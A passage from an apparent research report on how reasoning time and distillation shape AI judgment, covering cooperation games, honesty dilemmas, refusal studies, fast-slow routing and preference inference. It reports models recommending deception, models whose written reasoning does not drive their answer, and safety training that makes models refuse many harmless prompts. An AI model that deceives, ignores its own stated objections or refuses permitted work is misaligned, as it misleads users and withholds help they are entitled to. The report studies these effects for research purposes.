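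Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models on the same game.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Same model? | Contributed without | Contributed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | No | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | No | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | Yes | 99% | 93% |

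The biggest drops are between separate models, which differ in training as well as in how much time they have to think. Only one pair compared the same model with and without reasoning, and the drop there was 6 points. Reasoning also made Claude less generous in a simpler game, where it could give some of its 100 points to a partner who had none. It gave an average of 41 points without reasoning and 32 with it. So reasoning has an effect within a single model, but the comparisons between models probably exaggerate it.

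Selfishness is one possible explanation for such drops, but reasoning may instead make a model follow the payoffs more closely. That would reduce cooperation when defecting earns the player more and increase it when cooperating does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a *harmony game*, in which cooperating is also best for the individual player. Three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, cooperated every time, while models without reasoning made mistakes. The reasoning models also responded more to how their partner played. However, the comparison was again between different models, and each played the harmony game only once per condition.

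The developer's training choices seem to affect cooperation more than reasoning does. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict between private and joint gain, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its ordinary version and 26.5% in its thinking version.

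The effects of training can also change quickly. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Reasoning mattered less in Affonso's games than in Li and Shirado's single-round games, perhaps because Affonso's lasted several rounds and a model could respond to what its partner had done. On this evidence, a developer can't assume that a fast version of a model will be more generous than a slow one.

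### Honesty

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest. Their questions describe someone who would lose money by telling the truth. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting her would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chooses between an honest option and a deceptive one.

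In the direct condition, Yuan and colleagues measured the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A and B immediately after the question. The model wrote nothing first, which avoids the problem of hidden reasoning in the reply. In the other condition, they told the model to deliberate, sometimes for a set number of sentences between 1 and 64, before they measured the same probabilities.

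The models favored honesty about 80% of the time without reasoning. In every model family, reasoning raised the probability of the honest answer more often than it lowered it, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Most of these models were open and had 4 to 30 billion parameters. Reasoning also helped Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger commercial model, but the benefit was almost the same at its low, medium and high reasoning levels.

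Yuan and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes models more honest by leading them to good arguments for honesty. They showed another model the reasoning with the final decision removed and asked it to predict the answer. It was right about 97% of the time when the answer was honest, but only about 53% of the time when the answer was deceptive, which they describe as no better than chance. They conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain its effect.

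The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison with chance understates how much the reasoning reveals about the answer. The predictor expected deception in 53% of the cases that ended in deception and in only 3% of those that ended in honesty. The cases were evenly split between the two, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 75%. The reasoning doesn't explain the other 47% of the deceptive answers, which followed text that looked like the lead-up to an honest one.

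Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to push the model towards honesty. When they reworded a question, sampled a new answer or added noise inside the network, deceptive answers flipped much more often than honest ones.

Part of this asymmetry would appear in any model that is usually honest, for reasons unrelated to stability. If a model picked the honest option at random 80% of the time on every question, a second try would turn 80% of its deceptive answers honest and only 20% of its honest answers deceptive.

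In a more direct test, Yuan and colleagues took two runs that had ended in the same answer and gradually blended the network's internal states from just before that answer. In Gemma-3 12B, the answer held along the whole path for all 192 honest pairs, but for only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. In Qwen-3 4B, honest and deceptive pairs differed only slightly, and only after the researchers added noise. This supports their account, though the effect evidently varies between models.

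They also found that asking a model to reason could make its answer honest before it had written any reasoning. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the instruction itself. This matters for fast policies because the instruction adds almost no time. A developer could give a voice assistant such an instruction and test whether its answers still improve when it doesn't write out any reasoning.

The study measures what models recommend to someone else. A model that recommends honesty might still deceive when pursuing its own goals.

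*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) also found that a model's answer can contradict its written reasoning. The study gave models four conflicting estimates of a company's customer retention, one of them backed by an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 always spotted the error when it reviewed that claim alone. When it had to combine all four sources, its reasoning questioned the statistic only 15% of the time, and in 65% of those cases it endorsed the source anyway. The study didn't compare reasoning with direct answers, but it shows that a model can write down a good objection and then ignore it, and more time to reason won't help a model that does this.

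### Refusals

Developers often hope that reasoning will help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. A model can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, so a real improvement has to reduce one error without increasing the other.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared refusals with and without reasoning in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They generated 32 replies to each prompt in each condition and checked whether most were refusals. Reasoning did not change this result for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both types. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied with more requests, including harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more requests,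 including harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues also found that they could largely predict whether the model would refuse or answer before it had written any substantive reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one prompt that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84 to 95% of the time. A classifier that saw only the first word of the reasoning did little better than guessing, so the predictive information came from the model's internal state rather than the text.

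Prediction alone doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless. Reasoning might reliably lead from a certain kind of prompt to a refusal, in which case a classifier could learn to predict its result. Ri and colleagues therefore also tested how soon the outcome becomes fixed. They cut the reasoning off at various points, generated eight final replies from each, and calculated

$$4q(1-q)$$

where *q* is the share of replies that were refusals. This is 1 when the replies are evenly split and 0 when they all agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about what you'd get if 95% of replies went the same way.

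The later text often looked like deliberation but usually didn't affect the reply. In 15 to 34% of runs, the reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. But 71 to 92% of these switches had no detectable effect on the reply, and roughly three quarters of the switches came when the outcome was already settled. The few that had an effect nearly always moved the reply in the direction the text suggested, so these models can deliberate about safety but seldom do.

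A fast filter that classifies a reasoning model's first internal state could predict most of the model's refusals in milliseconds, without waiting for the reasoning. But it would also copy the model's mistakes. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts in this test, though Ri and colleagues had chosen difficult ones.

Training methods meant to make models deliberate about safety didn't solve the problem, and mostly made models refuse more often. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 45%. Sometimes the methods reduced refusals instead. Another method made GPT-OSS-20B refuse fewer harmless prompts, but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 27% to 72%.

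The effect of reasoning may also depend on model size. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, tested the Qwen3 family on 1,128 harmful requests with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, give riskier answers. It made the mid-sized models safer and more likely to refuse. In the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, it increased risk. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "always-help tendency", in which the model finds a legitimate-sounding reason for a harmful request and then gives a more usable answer.

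Only one model shows the reversal at the largest size, so it may come from that model's training and not its size. *SafeRBench* also contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would look safe. Its result for mid-sized models seems to conflict with that of Ri and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B complied more often with reasoning. The prompts may explain the difference, since Ri and colleagues used only difficult ones. To find out whether a fast version of a model is less safe, a developer will have to test that model on the kinds of requests it will receive.

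### Models and people compared

It's tempting to line these results up with the experiments on hurried people.

| | Models, with more reasoning | People, with more time |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1 to 9% of verdicts change, in no clear direction | Slightly fewer deontological answers, if any change |
| Cooperation | Large drops in some older models, small ones within Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash | No clear effect |
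| Honesty | More honest recommendations | Less honesty in deception games, more in some other work |

Li and Shirado reuse the title of the 2012 paper by Rand and colleagues and point out the parallel between GPT-4o and the people in that study. But 21 laboratories later failed to reproduce the human effect. If people don't become greedier when they stop to think, the models match a published claim about people rather than how people actually behave. The models' training data probably included that claim, along with many textbook discussions of why a rational player keeps her money.

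Even a match with a solid human finding would be weak evidence. More reasoning can make an answer either more or less cooperative, so two unrelated systems that both change will move in the same direction about half the time by chance.

The causes could also be different. Li and Shirado suggest that GPT-4o cooperates in direct mode because human feedback during training rewarded helpful, sociable behaviour, and they warn that AI doesn't necessarily follow human patterns. If so, its direct answer, unlike a person's hurried choice, comes from the kind of labels this report is about and may reflect what raters approved of when they had time to think. A company can also change a model's behaviour with its next release, as the fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models shows, so a match with people this year may not last until the next.

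The conflicting results on honesty are equally weak evidence. Yuan and colleagues contrast their models with people in deception games, who were more honest when hurried. Those people could gain money by lying, while the models had nothing to gain and were recommending what someone else should do, which is closer to a rater's job than a player's.

A fairer test would give people the same dilemmas and the same two options, with and without a deadline, and check whether extra thought changes the same answers in people as in models. Agreement on which answers change would be much less likely to happen by chance than agreement on the general direction of change. Even models show little of this agreement with one another. When Yuan and colleagues listed the scenarios in which reasoning turned a deceptive answer into an honest one, two models' lists overlapped by 17% on average.

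## Methods that carry slow judgment into fast action

Reasoning sometimes improves a model's answer, but it takes too long for a filter that has 30 milliseconds to respond or a voice assistant that has one second. Developers can train the fast system on the results of slow reasoning, or pair it with a slower one for hard cases. They can also change what they ask raters.

### Chess without search

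Chess is a good test of the first approach, distillation, because nearly all the relevant information is on the board. If a network plays worse than a chess engine from the same position, this is mostly because it does less computation, not because it has less information.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network scores each legal move in a single pass and picks the highest, without working through the opponent's possible replies.

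The network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But in a tournament between programs it rated 2299, while the Stockfish setting that produced its labels rated 2711. By the usual Elo formula, that 412-point gap means Stockfish would take about 91% of the points in games between them. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the network did better against people. For example, people tend to resign lost positions, and the network's occasional tactical mistakes may hurt it more against other programs.

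The labels caused another weakness because they recorded a forced win in three moves and one in five as the same 100% chance of winning, although Stockfish distinguishes between them. In won positions, the network therefore sometimes switched between plans and drew the game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by having Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99%. Preference data that treat two good replies as equal lose a similar distinction, which matters most when a system has to follow one plan over many steps.

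Search still helps strong networks. The network of Leela Chess Zero, another engine, had a rating of 2418 without search and 2858 with it. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) found that language models played several board games much better when they searched through possible moves.

### Which kinds of reasoning transfer

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on a language model in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, using Llama-2-70B-chat as its own teacher.

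1. The model answers a set of questions with a slow method, such as rephrasing each question first.
2. It repeats each question, and the researchers keep those where its answers are consistent. They don't need to know the right answers.
3. They discard the reasoning and train the model to give the final answer directly.

| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
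| Joining the last letters of words | 30% | 45% | 98% |
| Tracking a series of coin flips | 56% | 77% | 76% |
| Factual questions with a biased hint | 52% | 76% | 81% |
| Judging which of two answers is better (agreement with people) | 32% | 49% | 58% |
| School maths | 8% | 53% | 7% |

The student can beat its teacher because the second step removes many of the teacher's mistakes. Without that step, accuracy on the last-letter task was 87.5%. Some of the gain on this task also came from practice, since training the model on its own filtered direct answers raised accuracy to 69.5%.

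The judging task, which is the closest to a reward model's work, shows that at least some careful evaluation can be made quick. The slow method listed criteria, scored each answer on them and combined the scores, which took about 2,100 tokens, while the distilled model needed four. The distilled model was also more consistent, changing its verdict in 12% of cases when the two answers swapped places, compared with 57% before distillation.

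School maths didn't transfer at all. Later work seems to have solved this problem, but that depends on what counts as a direct answer. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model a full chain of reasoning and trained a second copy, which didn't see the chain, to match the first copy's word probabilities. On school maths, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 86% in direct mode and 94% with reasoning. After this training, it scored about 92% with an eighth of the reasoning mode's tokens. That is still nearly 300 tokens, enough to write out a solution, whereas Yu and colleagues' student used 18.

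Training the student to skip all the reasoning made it worse at a harder puzzle, which was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The model solved 92% of these puzzles with reasoning and 29% in direct mode. After the training, it wrote about 70 tokens and solved only 12%. Students that had to skip 30 to 70% of the reasoning beat their teacher by 4 or 5 points, using roughly half to two thirds of its tokens. A shortened chain like this might be fast enough for a voice assistant, but not for a safety filter.

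In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested distillation on choices between fixed options. They had a model reason about each question twice and recorded the probabilities it gave the options each time. They then trained it to produce the average of the two sets in a single pass, without reasoning first. On nearly 11,000 questions, the largest version scored 79.2%, compared with 79.5% for the original model with reasoning. A typical answer took about 0.1 seconds.

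The average combines results that differ by kind of question. The distilled model kept most of the benefit of reasoning on several tests of recognising intentions, emotions and harmful requests, but a quarter or less on two sets of hard exam questions. Duan and colleagues explain that a single pass can learn the result of weighing evidence for each option, but mostly can't reproduce a calculation with intermediate results. If they are right, a filter can probably learn to tell from a message's tone whether it's a threat, but would have more trouble working out whether a combination of doses is dangerous.

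A student also inherits its teacher's weaknesses. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the reasoning teacher did poorly, and distillation lowered the student's accuracy. The student should also practise in the mode it will use, because *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) found that improvements trained in direct mode didn't reliably carry over to reasoning mode.

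Training on probabilities rather than verdicts helps a model pass uncertain cases to a person. In the earlier filter example, leaving up 60% of messages at random is a bad policy, but the 60% is still useful. Because it is below the 83% certainty that the filter needs before acting, the filter can hand the message to a moderator. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. In Duan and colleagues' tests, the distilled model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for the confidence that the reasoning model wrote down.

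### Writing a program in advance

Slow reasoning can also produce a program instead of a trained network. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write control programs for 27 simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. The language model tests each program and uses the results to revise it. The finished program then runs on an ordinary processor without the language model.

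The best language model's programs averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.204 for the starting programs. The best standard reinforcement learning method scored 0.656, and five of the ten language models beat it. However, the best language model took 23 hours to develop its programs, compared with 5 hours for reinforcement learning. These tasks have clear scores and a modest number of measurements, and nobody could write such a program to recognise distress in a caller's voice. But a readable program is useful for a robot's reflexes because people can inspect it before it acts.

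Zheng and colleagues also give a simple account of when a fast student does better than its slow teacher. If *C* is how well a system would do with no time pressure and Λ is what it loses through delay, the teacher's advantage is

$$\big(C_{\text{teacher}} - C_{\text{student}}\big) - \big(\Lambda_{\text{teacher}} - \Lambda_{\text{student}}\big)$$

If the teacher's extra skill raises its score by 0.10 but its extra delay lowers it by 0.15, the student scores 0.05 higher. A developer who compares the two systems without counting delay would wrongly choose the teacher.

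### Slow supervision of a fast learner

Distillation needs a slow process that already gives good answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to build one for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. The person splits the question into easier ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer itself, so it can help with harder questions in the next round:

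$$M_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, M_n)\big)$$

Here *H* is the person and *M*ₙ is the model after *n* rounds. In this scheme, called iterated amplification, all the deliberation happens during training, and the final model answers at once.

The 2018 experiments used five algorithmic problems, including finding the shortest path through a graph, and a program rather than a person split up the questions. The model learned to solve them about as well as one trained on the correct answers. This shows that the loop can work when the right way to split a question is known, but not that people can split up a judgment about a distressed caller, where the answer may depend on how all the details fit together. Each round also relies on distillation, so a calculation that doesn't fit in one pass would fail here too.

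In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced many of the human labels with written principles. They had a model draft a reply to a harmful request, criticise the draft using one of the principles, and rewrite it. They then trained the model on the rewritten replies. Next, a model compared pairs of replies according to the principles, and its choices became the harmlessness labels for RLHF. People still supplied the helpfulness labels. The finished assistant replies without writing a critique first.

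People who compared the assistants found this one less harmful than ones trained with ordinary RLHF at a similar level of helpfulness. But the written critiques seem to have contributed little in large models, which did about as well when they rewrote a reply without criticising it first. Reasoning before a comparison made the labels extremely confident, and Bai and colleagues got better results after they limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60%. In a Bradley–Terry model, 60% corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.41, so the reward model learned which reply was better but little about how much better.

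With deliberative alignment, the final model still reasons before it answers. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) gave a reasoning model OpenAI's safety rules with each request and had it work out an answer from them. Another model, which could also see the rules, scored the results. The researchers then trained the model on the best examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall and apply them. After that, they used reinforcement learning. People wrote the rules, but the example answers were all generated by a model.

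| Method | Who deliberates in training | Does the final policy reason before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A person, with the current model's help | No |
| Constitutional AI | People who write the principles, then a model that criticises and compares replies | No |
| Deliberative alignment | People who write the rules, then a model that reasons about each request | Yes |

OpenAI's o1, trained with deliberative alignment, was harder to trick into harmful answers than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. More reasoning time helped on some tests, including a hard set of such tricks, but made little difference on others. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning seldom changes a refusal in open models, which also suggests that much of the benefit may come from the training itself. If so, a fast policy could keep some of that benefit without the reasoning. A developer could test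 this by training a filter on such a model's final verdicts, and Duan and colleagues' results on harmful requests suggest that it might work.

### Passing doubtful cases to a slower system

A fast system doesn't have to handle every case. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) suggested that a machine might switch to slow reasoning when the stakes are high, as well as when it has no quick solution. Most systems today use a simpler rule based on confidence. They act on the fast model's answer if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and otherwise pass the case on.

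In an example by Roitman, the system accepts the fast answer at a confidence of 0.85 or more and asks a person at 0.30 or less. A slow model handles everything in between. These thresholds don't suit tasks with only two options, because the more likely option always has a probability of at least 0.5, so no case would reach the person.

A better threshold takes account of the stakes. In the filter example, acting with probability *p* of being right is worth 3*p* − 2. Suppose a slow model would be right about the same message with probability *q*, and waiting for it costs *c*. The filter should pass the message on when

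$$3p - 2 < 3q - 2 - c, \quad \text{or} \quad p < q - \frac{c}{3}$$

If *q* is 0.95 and the penalty for delay is 0.1, the filter should act alone only when it is at least 92% sure. If the penalty is more than 0.35, using the slow model is worth less than the 0.5 for handing the message straight to a moderator, so the filter shouldn't use it at all. The relevant *q* is the slow model's accuracy on doubtful messages, which is probably lower than its overall accuracy.

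Average response time can be misleading. If the fast model takes 0.05 seconds, the slow one takes 2 seconds, and one case in five needs both, the average is 0.45 seconds. But a fifth of users wait more than two seconds. On a crisis line, those users could include the callers who most need a quick reply.

### When routing fails

Routing can't help much if the two models make the same mistakes. Roitman describes a study in which slower language models repeated about 96% of a fast judge's most confident errors. Even with ideal thresholds, combining the models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which routing wouldn't fix. In another study, the fast judge did little better than chance, so the system had to escalate at least 92% of cases to stay accurate.

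Confidence can also be uninformative. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that, by one common measure, small models were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, which makes a threshold on that measure useless. Handing off more cases can also make results worse. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), accuracy on three types of hallucination was highest when the first model handed off 20 to 30% of cases, but on a fourth type, handing off any cases made the results worse.

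*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) examined how well the confidence of several fast models separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The models chose commands in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. Five of them were right 54 to 60% of the time, but their confidence differed greatly in how well it made this separation. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best of them was more confident in the right one 89% of the time, and the worst 60%.

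Even the best model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones among situations of the same kind. Its confidence was high for fights, which it handled well, and low for exits, which it handled badly. A simple rule that handed off every exit decision might have worked as well. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that earlier studies of routing hadn't compared confidence with what a question's text already reveals about its difficulty.

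Some newer methods let developers set an error limit directly. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses past cases with known answers to find, for each new case, a set of answers that should include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system accepts it, and otherwise it passes the case on. The 5% error limit covers all cases, including those passed on, so if the system accepts only half of them, up to 10% of the accepted answers could be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and people trying to get around a safety filter will try to make theirs different.

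### Acting while the slow part thinks

Most tests of routing let the slow model take as long as it needs. In a simulated real-time test, Bailo kept Doom running while the slow model ran, and the fast model made a decision every half second, or 24 decisions during a 12-second run of the slow model. The slow model stepped in when the fast model's output had been uncertain three times in a row, or when the player was stuck, blocked, repeating commands or not reaching new areas.

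In untimed tests, routing by confidence improved accuracy by 13 points over routing at random, or by 8 when the options came in a random order. In the running game, no version of the system reached the exit in 33 games. The slow model's plans helped the player explore and open more doors. A fixed instruction to explore did too, but the player died more often with it. The slow model's written thoughts show one reason for the failures. It mistook ordinary doors for ones that need keys because the description of the game didn't distinguish them, and more thinking couldn't supply that information.

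Small errors add up when a fast model acts many times in a row. Duan and colleagues used Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options in a single pass, to pick each action of an agent in simulated customer service, while a language model filled in the details of each action. The median task took 161 seconds instead of 267, but the success rate fell from 77.6% to 66.1%. The slowest tasks took longer than before because the agent kept trying to recover from mistakes. Tasks averaged about 13 turns. If any mistake ruined a task, a drop in reliability from about 98% to 97% per turn would be enough to explain the lower success rate. A test of single decisions could easily miss a difference that small.

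Robot control systems usually divide work by time scale rather than difficulty. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025), a model for humanoid robots, runs a vision-language model about 10 times a second to interpret the scene and the instruction, and a movement controller about 120 times a second. Figure's Helix (2025) uses a similar design, with a slow part that updates 7 to 9 times a second and a controller that runs 200 times a second. The controller doesn't have to detect when to call the slow part, because the slow part is always running. But the controller can only act on the latest interpretation, so if the scene has changed since then, it may carry out a movement that no longer makes sense.

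Other robots replan when something goes wrong. In DoReMi, which Bailo describes, a vision-language model monitors the robot and triggers a new plan as soon as it detects a violated constraint.

The same division works on phones. Roitman describes Jev-Mobile, where a vision-language model sets goals and Jev chooses the individual taps. It completed 79% of tasks, compared with 84% when the larger model chose every step, but took about a third less time and cost 73% less on the tasks it completed. Whether these savings justify the lower completion rate depends on what a wrong tap can do. A payment to the wrong person is harder to undo than a mistake in a weather app.

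### Asking raters a different question

All these methods use the labels unchanged. A developer could instead ask raters what a system with the policy's limits should do. The earlier experiments on raters' beliefs about an agent support this only indirectly. Nobody appears to have described a fast policy's limits to one group of raters but not another, and then trained a system on each group's labels.

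For the silent caller, the developer could stop the recording at the moment when the assistant has to act. The rater would know only what the assistant knows, but could take ten minutes to choose what it should do next. This would make the labels easier to interpret, since a rater who has heard how the call ended may be judging with hindsight.

The options matter as much as the question. They should include "wait", "ask" and "hand off", and each should count as the right answer when the situation calls for it. In Bailo's Doom tests, the models could choose to wait, retreat or explore, but those actions were never the right answer under the test's rules. A model would have lost points for exploring even when it was stuck and had no better move.

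Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested a version of this change for clarifying questions in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They argue that raters undervalue such questions because they judge a reply before seeing what it leads to. They simulated the user's response and the model's next answer, then based the preference labels on how well that answer served the user. On ambiguous factual questions, models trained this way scored about 5% better than models trained on ordinary preferences. The result supports adding "ask" to the options, at least when someone can check the final answer. "Wait" and "hand off" need their own tests because a pause tries the caller's patience and a transfer takes up a counsellor's time.

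People could also settle rules before anyone is under pressure. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both do this, but in the original projects the developers chose the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had roughly 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They trained one model on those principles and another on principles written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language and maths.

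Rules made in advance may be no more considered than labels. Voting on a one-line principle takes seconds, and people may not see what it implies until they meet a difficult case. Reflective dialogue like that tested by Blair and colleagues could help. But a fast policy still has to apply the rule. "Remove threats and leave jokes" may come from months of public debate, but a filter can follow it only if it can tell a threat from a joke in 30 milliseconds.

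## Which judgment a learning system should follow

A moderator sees the message "I know where you park. See you at five." If she has one second to decide, she removes it. If she has ten minutes, she reads the whole thread, which is between two friends who tease each other constantly but quarrelled last week, concludes that the sender is probably joking, and leaves the message up. A developer training a filter to judge such messages in 30 milliseconds has to choose which verdict it should learn from, and he can't make that choice from data about the moderator alone.

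### Why behaviour can't settle it

At least two accounts fit what she did. She may want to remove only real threats, and wrongly remove some jokes when she hurries. Or she may want to remove anything that could frighten the recipient, and wrongly decide to leave some of it up when she has ten minutes to think. Both accounts predict the same verdicts at every deadline, so even a perfect experiment on time pressure would only measure the gap between her quick and slow verdicts, without showing which are mistaken.

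Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour π then satisfies

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function, some planner produces exactly her behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. This *identification problem* remains even for an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation.

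Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, but here three of the simplest are absurd.

- She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
- She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does and always fails to get it.

Each of these absurd accounts needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account is longer because it also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are simple, but they only argue informally that the realistic one is more complex. They also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost no complexity, so we can't use simplicity even to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

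The result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people think. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must share some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and the choice between hurried and reflective labels depends on an assumption of this kind.

Such assumptions can reverse a conclusion. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built an algorithm that allows for temptation and false beliefs. They gave it three of one person's lunch choices. She ate twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian cafe, which she reached by a long detour that avoided the donuts. The algorithm estimated a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, while a version that left out temptation inferred that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues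 used human opinion as their standard, but only 54% of the 50 people who saw the same choices thought she preferred the cafe, which is weak support for either conclusion.

In another case, someone set off towards the cafe but ended up at a donut shop, although another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. She might have given in to temptation, preferred the branch she went to, or not known about the nearer one. When people wrote their own explanations, they mentioned preferences and false beliefs more often than temptation. A moderator's hasty verdict can also come from a false belief rather than different values. If she missed a line saying that the friends share a lift home at five, nearly everyone would follow her later verdict. The choice is harder when she knew the same facts both times.

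### Training on the considered verdict

The most common normative assumption is that the considered verdict is what the person really wants. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, builds it into a model of a dieter who chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 gives the donut a reward of 1 and the kale 0. System 2 gives the donut −1 and the kale 1. The dieter picks the option *a* with the highest value of

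$$V(a) = r_2(a) - \psi\,\big[\max_{a'} r_1(a') - r_1(a)\big]$$

where ψ measures how hard it is to override System 1. The donut scores −1 and the kale scores 1 − ψ, so she eats the donut if ψ is above 2. If she orders today for tomorrow, both rewards are in the future, which System 1 discounts more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2, which Peysakhovich uses in a simulation, she orders kale as long as ψ is below 3.3. A dieter with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

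Peysakhovich simulated such people and applied a standard method for inferring rewards, which assumes that a person pursues one consistent goal. The method inferred that they like donuts, so an assistant that relied on it would offer them one. Methods with the right model of how the two systems interact inferred that only System 1 rewards donuts. But when Peysakhovich gave one of these methods a slightly wrong model of the interaction, it made the same mistake as the standard method.

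The same model can describe the moderator. Suppose that removing the message has the donut's rewards, leaving it up has the kale's, and haste raises ψ. She then removes the message when ψ is above 2 and leaves it up when ψ is lower. The developer could collect labels under several deadlines, estimate both reward functions, and train the filter on *r*₂. But nothing in the data shows that *r*₂ is the right target. Peysakhovich acknowledges that we can use the model to judge whether an intervention helps someone only if we assume that System 2's utility is the true one.

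Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue for the same target in *The Inversion Problem* (2023). An inversion problem arises when a developer wants to know someone's state of mind, such as a preference or an expert opinion, but can only record behaviour. They compare this with sonar, which records how long an echo takes to return and relies on physics to convert that time into a distance. Radiologists, for example, may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm that predicted their reports perfectly would reproduce those errors. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

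Like Agan and colleagues, they suggest using a small sample of careful judgments to correct a large sample of quick ones. Suppose moderators remove 70% of messages that mention someone's whereabouts when they judge at a glance, but only 40% when they have ten minutes. Suppose they remove 30% of insults either way. The developer could then adjust the quick labels on whereabouts and leave those on insults alone. A few thousand careful labels would be enough, as long as they cover each kind of message.

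*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) gives another reason for such a correction. It models System 1 with the Luce rule, in which people choose at random but favour more attractive options, and System 2 as always choosing the option with the highest utility. With two options, the Luce rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If this model of the two systems is right, a standard reward model trained on quick labels learns how attractive the options are at first sight, which may differ from their utility.

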